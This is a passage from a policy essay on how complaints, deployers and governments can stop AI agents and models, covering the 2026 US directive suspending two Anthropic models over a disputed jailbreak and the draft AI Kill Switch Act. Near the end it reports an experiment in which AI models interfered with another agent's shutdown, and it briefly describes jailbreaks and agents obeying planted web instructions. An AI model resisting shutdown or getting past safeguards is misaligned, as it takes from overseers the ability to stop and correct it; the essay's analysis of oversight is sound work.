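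Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn the person first and can suspend processing only for a reasonable period. It must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their total these were, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. The platform doesn't need a court order, and someone who makes an occasional honest mistake keeps the right to report.

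Like the Act's complaint procedure, the rule exempts small platforms and may not cover private agents. It applies only to frequent offenders, so it does not reach a competitor who sends one well-timed false report, and someone with 65 accounts can lose one and keep using the rest. A deployer can copy the rule in its own terms and partly solve the problem of multiple accounts by limiting what new complainants can trigger. Their reports would still prompt a check, but would not pause the agent automatically until some of their earlier reports had proved accurate.

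### Safeguards for users and for honest reporters

Anyone who asks a deployer to stop someone else's agent should normally identify themselves, state what the agent did and when, and include any records they have. The deployer shouldn't demand more than a victim can know. In July, Hugging Face could have supplied times, internet addresses and stolen credentials, but not the name of the agents' operator. A small forum may have only a few screenshots, which are enough if they match the deployer's log.

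The deployer should give the user the substance of the complaint and a chance to answer it. The two weeks that copyright law allows would be too long for an agent that is booking tomorrow's train. If the alleged harm is minor, the deployer could give the user a few hours to reply before it acts. If the harm is serious and in progress, the deployer should pause the agent first and hear from the user afterwards. If it suspects that the user directed the agent to cause the harm, it should delay telling them about the complaint, since a warning would give them time to delete evidence or move to another service.

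Deployers can apply penalties in stages. A complainant who carelessly reports the wrong agent should get a correction, and one who does so repeatedly should lose the right to automatic treatment of their reports. A sender who deliberately deceives, such as by fabricating logs or planting a trap, should be liable for the user's losses. A fixed minimum award of perhaps $1,000 would make it worthwhile for a household to pursue a clear case in small claims court. The award should still require proof that the sender acted knowingly, because a forum volunteer who feared having to pay for every mistake would stop reporting.

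Requiring people to identify themselves can also harm or deter some of those whose reports matter most. An employee may discover that her company's agents are sending fraudulent invoices, or a woman may realise that a former partner is using an agent to track her. Either could suffer badly if the deployer passed her name to the agent's user, and may say nothing if she thinks it will.

Confidentiality solves much of this, because the deployer can know who complained without telling the user. Under the Digital Services Act, someone who reports illegal content usually gives a name and email address, but the platform reveals their identity to the affected user only where strictly necessary. The Act doesn't ask for a name in reports of certain sexual offences against children. A deployer could also remove identifying details from the evidence before showing it to the user, though a user with only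 one employee who has access to the invoices will still guess who complained.

Some people won't trust the deployer either, especially if they work for it. Deployers should check the log when they receive an anonymous report, but should not shut an agent down on the report alone. An honest reporter loses little under this rule when the log shows the misconduct, because the deployer can then act on its own evidence. In copyright disputes, by contrast, a host usually has no records showing who owns a song.

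Anonymous reports remain a problem when the log isn't enough to check them. The log may show that an agent sent a woman 40 messages, but not that she had asked its user to leave her alone. The deployer could limit the agent to one message a day to her address while it tries to confirm the report, perhaps through a victim-support organisation that knows her and can vouch for her. The user loses very little if the report is false, but the woman may still receive a message she dreads if it is true, so a credible threat of violence would justify blocking all contact at once.

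## Limits on government shutdown orders

A government can order a deployer to stop an agent, whereas a website can only ask, and one government order can halt every agent that runs on a given model. In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. The AI Kill Switch Act would create an emergency shutdown power with more safeguards than export law but some serious gaps.

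### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners that use it to defend against cyberattacks.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models from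 everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

Anthropic's older models stayed available, so a business could usually switch its agents from Fable 5 to another model if it knew they ran on Fable 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that the disruption may be greatest for companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model, and advises customers to check which of their internal tools and agents called Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The think tank CEPA says the order hurt cyber defenders, although it was meant to stop attackers.

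Nationality was a poor way to separate dangerous users from harmless ones. The government feared that someone could trick Fable 5 into helping with a cyberattack, and the trick would work just as well for an American. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have cut off a German hospital but not an American criminal. The order probably used nationality because export law controls transfers to foreigners.

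### The disputed evidence

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, presented it. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a last resort.

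*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to invent a danger.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It understood that the jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. The company later reviewed Amazon's report with the government. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its older models, could also write the same exploit code.

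Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in this result, since it wanted to put the models back on sale. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If Anthropic reports their view accurately, it is better evidence than the company's own tests, because the department issued the order and had no reason to overstate the safeguards' strength.

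Both sides may have been right about what they saw. Amazon's method did get past a safeguard, and the results seem to have been minor. A determined attacker might have been able to use the same method to obtain something much worse, and showing that other models could reproduce Amazon's examples doesn't fully rule that out. But a government should have some evidence of that danger before it withdraws a product from everyone.

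The evidence about the government's motives is mixed. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Both facts suggest hostility to Anthropic. But Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, so it was worried about more than Anthropic. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default.

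### The case for acting within hours

If Fable 5's filters had really failed, waiting for a public hearing would have been dangerous. An attacker can copy a jailbreak in seconds, and publishing the evidence could teach others how to use it. A mistaken withdrawal would also have caused relatively little disruption, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Few businesses can have come to depend on it, and most could return to an older model.

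Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, without success. If so, the company had some warning, but its customers still had none.

These are good reasons for a quick order, but they don't explain why it lacked other safeguards. The Commerce Department could have sent its evidence to Anthropic in confidence, with the letter or over the following weekend. It could have asked independent experts to check Amazon's findings within a few days. No law set a threshold for how dangerous a model had to be before the government could withdraw it, which is why Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless".

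The department could also have issued a narrower order, such as telling Anthropic to send every request involving program code to an older model while the two sides examined the jailbreak. People could then have kept using Fable 5 to plan a holiday or translate a letter, though programmers would have lost it. This order was probably worth trying, even though it relied on a filter and a filter had just failed, because recognising program code is much easier than recognising an attacker's intentions.

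### How access returned

The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) quotes him as saying that safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). The letter did not clear Fable 5.

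Lutnick's department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day through Anthropic's own products, while access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds was to follow as soon as possible. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who is using a model, because a power company looking for flaws in its own software is a much safer user than an anonymous member of the public. But the same reasoning applied on 12 June, when the government could have exempted vetted American defenders, or at least given Anthropic a few hours to list them. Instead, those defenders went without Mythos 5 for two weeks.

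Anthropic also trained a new safety filter that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption from the order continued after it ended.

In the letter lifting the ban on Fable 5, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The company separately promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster reports of jailbreaks and a share of its computing power for government testing and research. Some of these commitments extended work the two sides were already doing, and many may improve security. But a company whose newest product is off the market is in a weak position to refuse requests, and outsiders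 can't tell which promises, if any, were conditions for lifting the ban.

### Does using a model count as an export?

The June order was the first known American use of export controls to restrict a specific frontier model on national-security grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

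Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the June letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. It also cited a law that fits the order better, one that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

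More basically, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. Anthropic's customers send questions and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. Rozenshtein points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

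He suggests the government could argue that some answers are exports. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop controlled items, and the controlled list includes some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone build such software might be an export. That would justify blocking those answers, but to ban all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block them.

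The Harvard essay is more sceptical. It replies that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not refer to particular answers. The department might respond that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay answers that people can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code, with difficulty, from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

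Rozenshtein calls the legal basis plausible, while the essay calls it novel and uncertain. Either way, export law is badly suited to shutdown orders. It lets officials act quickly and secretly against one company, and it exempts most decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies in court.

### What the courts have done

On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive. According to the Harvard essay, the company disputes whether access to a model is an export and also relies on a legal protection for "informational materials". The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

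In a related dispute, a US judge threw out a Pentagon directive against Anthropic, according to Geo News. Hegseth had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, as part of an effort to restrict government agencies' use of its models, and Anthropic sued. Geo News still described the lawsuit as under way on 1 July.

That ruling shows that an AI company can win against the government even when officials cite security. But the Pentagon's measure concerned what the government would use, whereas the June directive took a product away from the public. A lawsuit is also a better remedy for a blacklisting that could last for years than for a ban that lasts less than three weeks, because customers may have their model back or have moved to another one by the time a judge has heard both sides.

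### How an order under the Kill Switch Act would work

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents are grave harm and several kinds of evasion or loss of control. Consultation could prevent a factual mistake, but neither official consulted could veto the order. All three officials serve the same president, so the consultation would not be an independent check.

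The Secretary could then order a response proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to the company's servers, so the company would carry out the order itself. This is a modest safeguard against secret shutdowns, since at least some of the company's staff would have to know about the order.

As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or another review. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a report covering the decision, the actions ordered and the company involved.

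The table applies the bill's deadlines to an order that arrives, like the June directive, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

| Step | Deadline in the draft | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | Sunday 14 June, 5:21 p.m. |
| Secretary answers | 5 days after the request; silence counts as refusal | Friday 19 June |
| Company asks a federal appeals court in Washington for review | 60 days after the order | Tuesday 11 August |
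| Court decides | None | No fixed date |
| Secretary reports to Congress | None | No fixed date |
| Order ends | None | No fixed date |

A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. That is sensible for a model doing serious damage, because otherwise any company could keep its model running for another week by filing a request. But a company that was wrongly shut down would stay shut down while the official who issued the order decided whether it had been a mistake.

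Treating the Secretary's silence as refusal is better for the company than letting the Secretary postpone an answer indefinitely. The draft also lets the company go to court straight away, without waiting for the answer. Federal appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an order while they consider a case, and nothing in the draft prevents this. A company with good evidence might therefore get relief within days, though the draft does not guarantee it.

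The draft gives companies more protection against fines than against shutdowns. Before fining a company for defying an order, the Secretary must give it reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The company has no such right before a shutdown order, even though a day offline could cost it more than the maximum fine of $20 million. An emergency can justify this difference for a few days, but the difference becomes harder to defend as the shutdown continues.

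### What the draft leaves out

The draft does not specify how sure the Secretary must be. "Determines" could mean anything from a strong suspicion to near certainty, and the evidence will often be ambiguous. If an agent's actions are missing from a log, for example, the agent may have hidden them or the logging software may have failed. A court would probably ask whether the Secretary's conclusion was reasonable, but only after the model had been shut down.

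The probability of harm that justifies withdrawing a model depends on the losses at stake, so a single percentage in the law would not work. If wrongly withdrawing a model would cost $50 million, and rightly withdrawing it would prevent a $1 billion loss, the earlier decision rule justifies withdrawal once the probability of that loss reaches about 5%. Requiring the Secretary to be more than 50% sure would be far too strict. But if the loss were only $1 million, a 5% probability would be a poor reason to withdraw the model. Congress could require reasonable grounds based on specific evidence, and make the Secretary record the likely harm, its probability and why a milder measure would not be enough. Officials might invent precise figures to satisfy such a rule, so it should accept rough ranges.

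An order would also have no expiry date. It would remain in force until the Secretary lifted it or a court overturned it, even if the company fixed the fault on the third day. The Secretary would not have to review the evidence again and might have little incentive to, since officials are likely to get more blame for restoring a dangerous model than for keeping a harmless one offline.

The draft also doesn't set conditions for restarting the model. The company might offer a repair without knowing what would satisfy the Secretary, who could keep raising the requirements or ask for something unrelated to the danger. The June negotiations show how much can depend on private discussions when no rule governs the model's return.

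The last gap is that users could not seek review of an order themselves. Only the company could ask the Secretary or the appeals court to review it. Users would receive notice "to the extent practicable", but the notice would not have to include reasons. If an order suspended the wholesaler's account because someone had confused its invoice agent with a fraudulent one, the AI company might not think one small customer was worth a lawsuit. It might also prefer to keep quiet if it was asking the same officials for permission to release its next model. A simple form for reporting mistaken identity would not overwhelm the courts, as letting every user sue separately could.

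Secrecy would make these problems harder for outsiders to notice. Under the draft, freedom-of-information laws would not cover non-public information that companies submit, and the Secretary would not have to publish the report to Congress. Some details could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, but the Secretary could still publish the date of each order, its legal ground, the number of customers affected and the date it ended.

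### Whether the bill would have covered Fable 5

Congressman Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The bill as drafted probably would not solve that problem, although his announcement presents it as a solution. Nobody has shown that Fable 5 caused any of the harms the bill lists, escaped control or hid anything. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness in the model's safeguards, but the draft excludes structured testing.

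The government could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer never intended, which is one of the listed incidents. That argument would be weak when the goal was to find flaws in code, since Fable 5 also does this for legitimate users. The Secretary would also have had to show that the incident happened outside testing.

If Congress wants the power to cover dangerous weaknesses that no one has exploited yet, it should create a separate ground with a high threshold, such as independent confirmation that a jailbreak unlocks capabilities that weaker models lack. Anthropic has proposed a similar scheme that would score each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use in an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests were fair.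 Because AI companies are drafting the scheme, an independent body should check the scores before a government relies on them.

Even if Congress added every missing safeguard to the draft, the Commerce Department could avoid them all by using export controls and sending another "is informed" letter. The bill would protect companies and users much better if it made its own procedure the only way to order an emergency shutdown, with an exception for genuine exports such as sending a model's weights abroad.

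### Proposals from Kennedy and Newsom

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and would make the developer, not the government, responsible for using it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended rule that could reach search engines and medical software, and that he proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

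Paul's objection blocked only the shortcut, so the Senate could still consider the bill in the ordinary way. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

Kennedy's approach removes the danger that an official will misuse an emergency order. But it does little about a company that fails to notice a problem or doesn't want to interrupt its sales. OpenAI already had the power to halt its own agents in July, but the attack on Hugging Face still went ahead because nobody acted effectively on the warnings. A company could also misuse its shutdown button against a customer, although it could do that without a new law.

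In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that asks state agencies to study a kill switch for the most advanced models but does not require one. The agencies had until 16 November to report whether a mandatory switch was feasible, according to the Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The governor's announcement five days after the order, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), describes the work more ambitiously as "advancing creation" of a switch.

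In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to build in a way to shut down their models. His new order seeks recommendations on outside safety evaluators, independent checks of companies' safety plans and wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session but have no legal force by themselves. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so any lasting system will depend on the legislature and the next governor.

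Independent experts may matter as much as the power to order a shutdown. If they already work inside a company, they could quickly tell officials whether an alarm is serious. The federal FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. According to WLRN, besides granting the power to suspend development, it would create a senior Commerce Department official for AI security who could license independent organisations to assess companies. Neither plan would prevent an official from ignoring the experts, but a written assessment would make a baseless order harder to defend in court.

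### The political argument

The Kill Switch Act's supporters point out that no law requires developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and they argue that reliable controls would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast," meaning that customers will trust agents with more important work if someone can stop them. This argument supports requiring developers to have a way to shut down their systems, but it doesn't show that the government should be able to use it, since a car's brakes are useful because the driver controls them.

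Lieu's announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll, which it describes as finding that 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. Some of those voters might still object to an official ordering a shutdown with no expiry date and no appeal for users.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the bill is more likely to cause harm than to stop an emergency. He doubts the government could act quickly enough to halt a cyberattack. The June directive partly undermines this objection, because it removed two models worldwide within hours. But speed helps only if officials know which model to stop, and nobody knew that during the Hugging Face intrusion.

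Thierer has a stronger argument when he warns that a mandatory government switch over an AI model, which millions of people use to communicate, would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if someone abused it. Reason adds that a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because people feared that government control would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. Narrower grounds for a shutdown and earlier court intervention weaken this objection.

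Thierer also fears that companies will meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better, which he calls a "false baseline of safety". He also worries that American companies will be at a disadvantage against Chinese developers, whom American law doesn't govern. The cost of maintaining a switch seems unlikely to decide that competition, because the bill covers only large companies. The risk of an unpredictable shutdown could matter more. A foreign hospital might reasonably avoid an American model if the US government can withdraw it suddenly and without explanation. CEPA reports that the June directive angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

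Another objection concerns security. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the bill to a 1990s US government plan for an encryption chip that officials could unlock. Critics feared that built-in government access would also help attackers. An attacker who gained control of a shutdown system could cut off every hospital and bank that relied on a model. But the comparison is weaker than it seems, because the bill would leave the switch with the company, and companies that serve models from their own machines can already withdraw them. The bill should still require companies to protect the switch from intruders.

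The Trump administration has carried out a broader shutdown than many AI bills provide for. No statute was written specifically to limit such orders, so companies remain exposed to them unless a new law passes. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September, after the shutdown, that AI legislation can't be rushed.

Rozenshtein therefore argues that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government is to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar shortly before the directive. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that third-party assessment found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei has a commercial interest in predictable rules, and large companies can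 afford testing more easily than small ones. But the June dispute supports his case for outside assessment, because the government and Anthropic disagreed about a technical fact that independent testers could have checked.

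## Review, time limits and restarting an agent

Independent testers may find that an official or a company has stopped a harmless agent, but the agent will stay off unless someone is required to act on that finding. The safeguards that apply after a stop determine how long a mistake lasts. They are most useful when the stop was urgent, because whoever ordered it had little time to check the evidence. American judges face a similar problem when one party asks them to restrain another who hasn't yet had a chance to reply.

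### The temporary restraining order

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the person it restrains. For example, a judge can forbid a departing salesman to sell his employer's customer list, which he could do before a hearing if he were notified of the request. The employer must swear to specific facts showing that it will suffer immediate harm that money could not put right, and its lawyer must explain in writing why the salesman shouldn't be notified first.

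The order must state its reasons and describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. It expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it, according to a summary by Florida Justice. The exact limit is somewhat arbitrary. An older Texas rule, in South Texas College of Law's *Rule 680. Temporary Restraining Order*, allowed ten days.

The salesman can ask the court to cancel or change the order before it expires, on two days' notice or less if the judge agrees, according to the text in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. At the full hearing, the employer must argue for a longer order, or the court must lift the existing one.

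The employer must also give security, a sum that the judge considers enough to cover the salesman's costs and damages if the restraint proves wrongful. The U.S. Department of Justice tells its lawyers that the security becomes payable only after a final judgment in the restrained party's favour. But in *U.S. D.I.D. Corp. v. Windstream Communications, Inc.* (2014), where a company had obtained a restraining order and then withdrawn its lawsuit, the Second Circuit held that a judge could still award damages from the security after first finding that the restraint was wrongful.

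The US government never has to give security, so the rule exempts the party whose stops can do the most damage.

Two weeks would be far too long to stop an agent that is running an errand such as buying windscreen wipers, and no household will hire a lawyer to get it restarted. But the principle behind the rule suits agents. One-sided evidence can justify a short stop, and anyone who wants a longer one has to bring better evidence and let the other side respond.

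The earlier decision rule, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*), leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a rightful stop prevents a $200 loss (*L*), and keeping a harmless agent off costs its user (*C*) $1 for an hour, $20 for a day and $150 for a week. Then *p* must exceed about 0.5% to justify a stop of an hour, 9% for a day and 43% for a week. If a monitor's flags are right 1% of the time, a flag would justify pausing the agent for an hour but not for a day.

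### A wrongful stop, hour by hour

Suppose a camera shop's security software reports that the household's shopping agent has been trying out stolen card numbers, but the culprit is another agent using a copy of the household agent's identifier. The accusation is serious enough for the deployer to pause the household's agent before checking whether the report is true. The times below are illustrative.

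| Time | What happens | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The shop sends a signed report with the times, the identifier and copies of the requests | The deployer has specific facts to check |
| 9:01 | The deployer's software pauses the agent and saves its log, its unfinished order and the pages it has read | Nobody loses the evidence or the work |
| 9:02 | The household receives the accusation, the time the pause will end and a way to object | The user can answer |
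| 9:20 | The household replies that it only asked for wipers | The reviewer hears both sides |
| 10:00 | An employee who had no part in the pause compares the report with the log, which shows the agent reading a wiper size chart on another site | Someone independent finds the mistake |
| 10:05 | The employee ends the pause, and the software checks whether the wiper order went through before the agent tries again | The household doesn't get two sets of wipers |
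| 1:00 p.m. | The pause would have ended now if no one had renewed it | A forgotten complaint can't keep the agent off indefinitely |
| Next day | The deployer warns the shop about the copied identifier | The shop can look for the real culprit |
| End of the month | The deployer adds one reversed pause, lasting 64 minutes, to its published figures | Outsiders can see how often it makes this mistake |

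The agent must not be able to alter the saved record. Perez recommends keeping essential records where an agent can't reach them, and warns that cutting the power to a machine can corrupt its logs. The record will also contain much about the household's private life, so the deployer should delete its extra copy once the deadline for complaints and claims has passed.

Someone also has to check that the agent's unfinished work is safe to leave. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec, and relied partly on air brakes to hold it. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut off its engine, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A paused shopping agent is much less dangerous, but it may have scheduled payments that will still go out.

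Large deployers could staff this kind of review. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against account bans in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 66,000 hours, the work of about 65 full-time employees over those six months. A small deployer might have to share reviewers with others or rely more on automatic expiry.

### When time runs out

Automatic expiry is risky if the agent is in fact dangerous. If the reviewer is ill and nobody reads the log that would have confirmed the agent was trying stolen cards, the agent resumes at one o'clock and tries more of them. Letting the agent restart when nobody renews the pause is reasonable for a low-stakes complaint. For an alleged crime or a danger to life, the deadline should instead trigger an alert to a more senior person, who must renew the pause with reasons or lift it.

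Aviation regulators sometimes ground aircraft without setting a time limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes and before anyone had established the cause. The order took effect immediately, although aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. It remained in force until 18 November 2020. Under a fixed 14-day limit, the aircraft would have returned to service without a repair.

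Perez proposes that emergency orders against AI agents should expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. With a 60-day limit, the FAA would have needed about ten renewals to keep the 737 MAX grounded. An authority that can point to an unrepaired fault could do this with modest paperwork, but one with no evidence would find it much harder to keep renewing.

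### Conditions for restarting

Before the 737 MAX could fly again, Boeing had to change the plane's software, pilots needed new training, and the FAA had to review and recertify the aircraft. The FAA then listed the corrections each aircraft needed before its next flight. By contrast, Fable 5 returned after Anthropic trained a new safety filter, but no published rule had made the filter a condition of its return. Perez proposes that every emergency order state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them.

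The conditions for restarting an agent should match the cause of the stop. The household's agent should restart without conditions, because it did nothing wrong. An agent that followed instructions planted on a web page should be blocked from that page and tested on similar ones. If somebody has stolen an agent's passwords, the user must replace them before the agent restarts. The authority should be able to add a condition if it discovers a second fault, but not to require something unrelated, such as a share of the company's computing power.

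Some faults can be repaired while the system stays in use. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature. It sent the cars a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and none of them had to leave the road. A deployer could similarly restore an agent with its spending limit reduced to $20 while engineers work on a permanent repair.

Agents may also resist a stop less if it is easy to reverse. Financial Express describes a September 2026 experiment in which Amelie Knecht and three colleagues tested whether AI models would interfere with another agent's shutdown. The models interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs, and did so more often when the shutdown was harder to reverse. The settings were artificial, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents in real use.

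### Who should approve a stop

Banks often require two employees to approve a large payment, and a deployer could require the same for stopping an agent. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each approves 10% of unjustified stops and refuses 10% of justified ones. If both must agree, they approve 1% of the unjustified stops but refuse 19% of the justified ones. If either can order a stop alone, they approve 19% of the unjustified stops and refuse 1% of the justified ones. In practice, the second reviewer may follow the first, in which case requiring both to agree would block fewer stops of both kinds.

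One person, or a monitor, should be able to pause an agent for a few hours, because a mistaken pause that short does little harm. Two people who have both seen the evidence should have to approve a permanent ban or the withdrawal of a model. In an emergency, if the second person doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the first could act alone, but the stop should then expire sooner than if both had approved it.

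The person who complains about someone else's agent should not also decide whether to stop it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, the state of California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and gave the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one. On modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations the alarm only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Leaving that decision to the driver limits the damage from misuse, and one British train company recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018.

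Separating the two roles can fail if the decider doesn't respond. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. A website operator who reports an agent and hears nothing may likewise act alone and block every agent from the same deployer. Acknowledging the report immediately and saying when a decision will be made would make that less likely.

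### Permission before a stop or review after it

The main objection to all these safeguards is that they take time while an agent does damage. The objection is strong against requiring permission before a stop. Hugging Face halted the July intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, and having to ask a court first would only have helped the intruders.

American law uses both arrangements. As Perez explains, a workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court to do it. The FAA can ground aircraft itself and defend the decision in court later. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA can issue its own emergency order, lasting up to 60 days, when a lawsuit isn't practicable.

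A simple model helps to compare the two. Let *q* be the share of proposed stops that are justified, *h* the damage a harmful agent does each hour, *c* the hourly cost of stopping a harmless one, and *t* the hours a review takes. Requiring permission first leaves harmful agents running during the review, at an average cost of *q* × *h* × *t* for each proposed stop. Stopping first keeps harmless agents off during the review, at an average cost of (1 − *q*) × *c* × *t*. The review time appears on both sides and cancels out, so stopping first is better when

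*q* × *h* > (1 − *q*) × *c*.

Suppose 10% of proposed stops are justified. If a harmful shopping agent does $50 of damage an hour and pausing a harmless one costs $2 an hour, waiting for permission costs an average of $5 an hour and stopping first costs $1.80. Now suppose the proposal is to withdraw a whole model, where a harmful model would do $2 million of damage an hour and withdrawing a harmless one would cost $1 million an hour. Waiting then costs an average of $200,000 an hour and stopping first costs $900,000. In that case, an official should get permission first, unless the evidence puts the chance that withdrawal is justified well above 10% or the harm would be irreversible.

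The model assumes that harm builds up steadily and that the review always reaches the right answer. Even so, it shows that a slow review increases the harm under either arrangement, so paying for a fast one is worthwhile whichever arrangement a legislature chooses.

Delaying the agent's actions is another way to gain time. Perez suggests requiring a waiting period before certain actions become irreversible, such as holding a bank transfer before it settles or keeping a deleted file recoverable. A reviewer could decide during that period, and both wrongful and missed stops would do less damage. He would limit this to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay.

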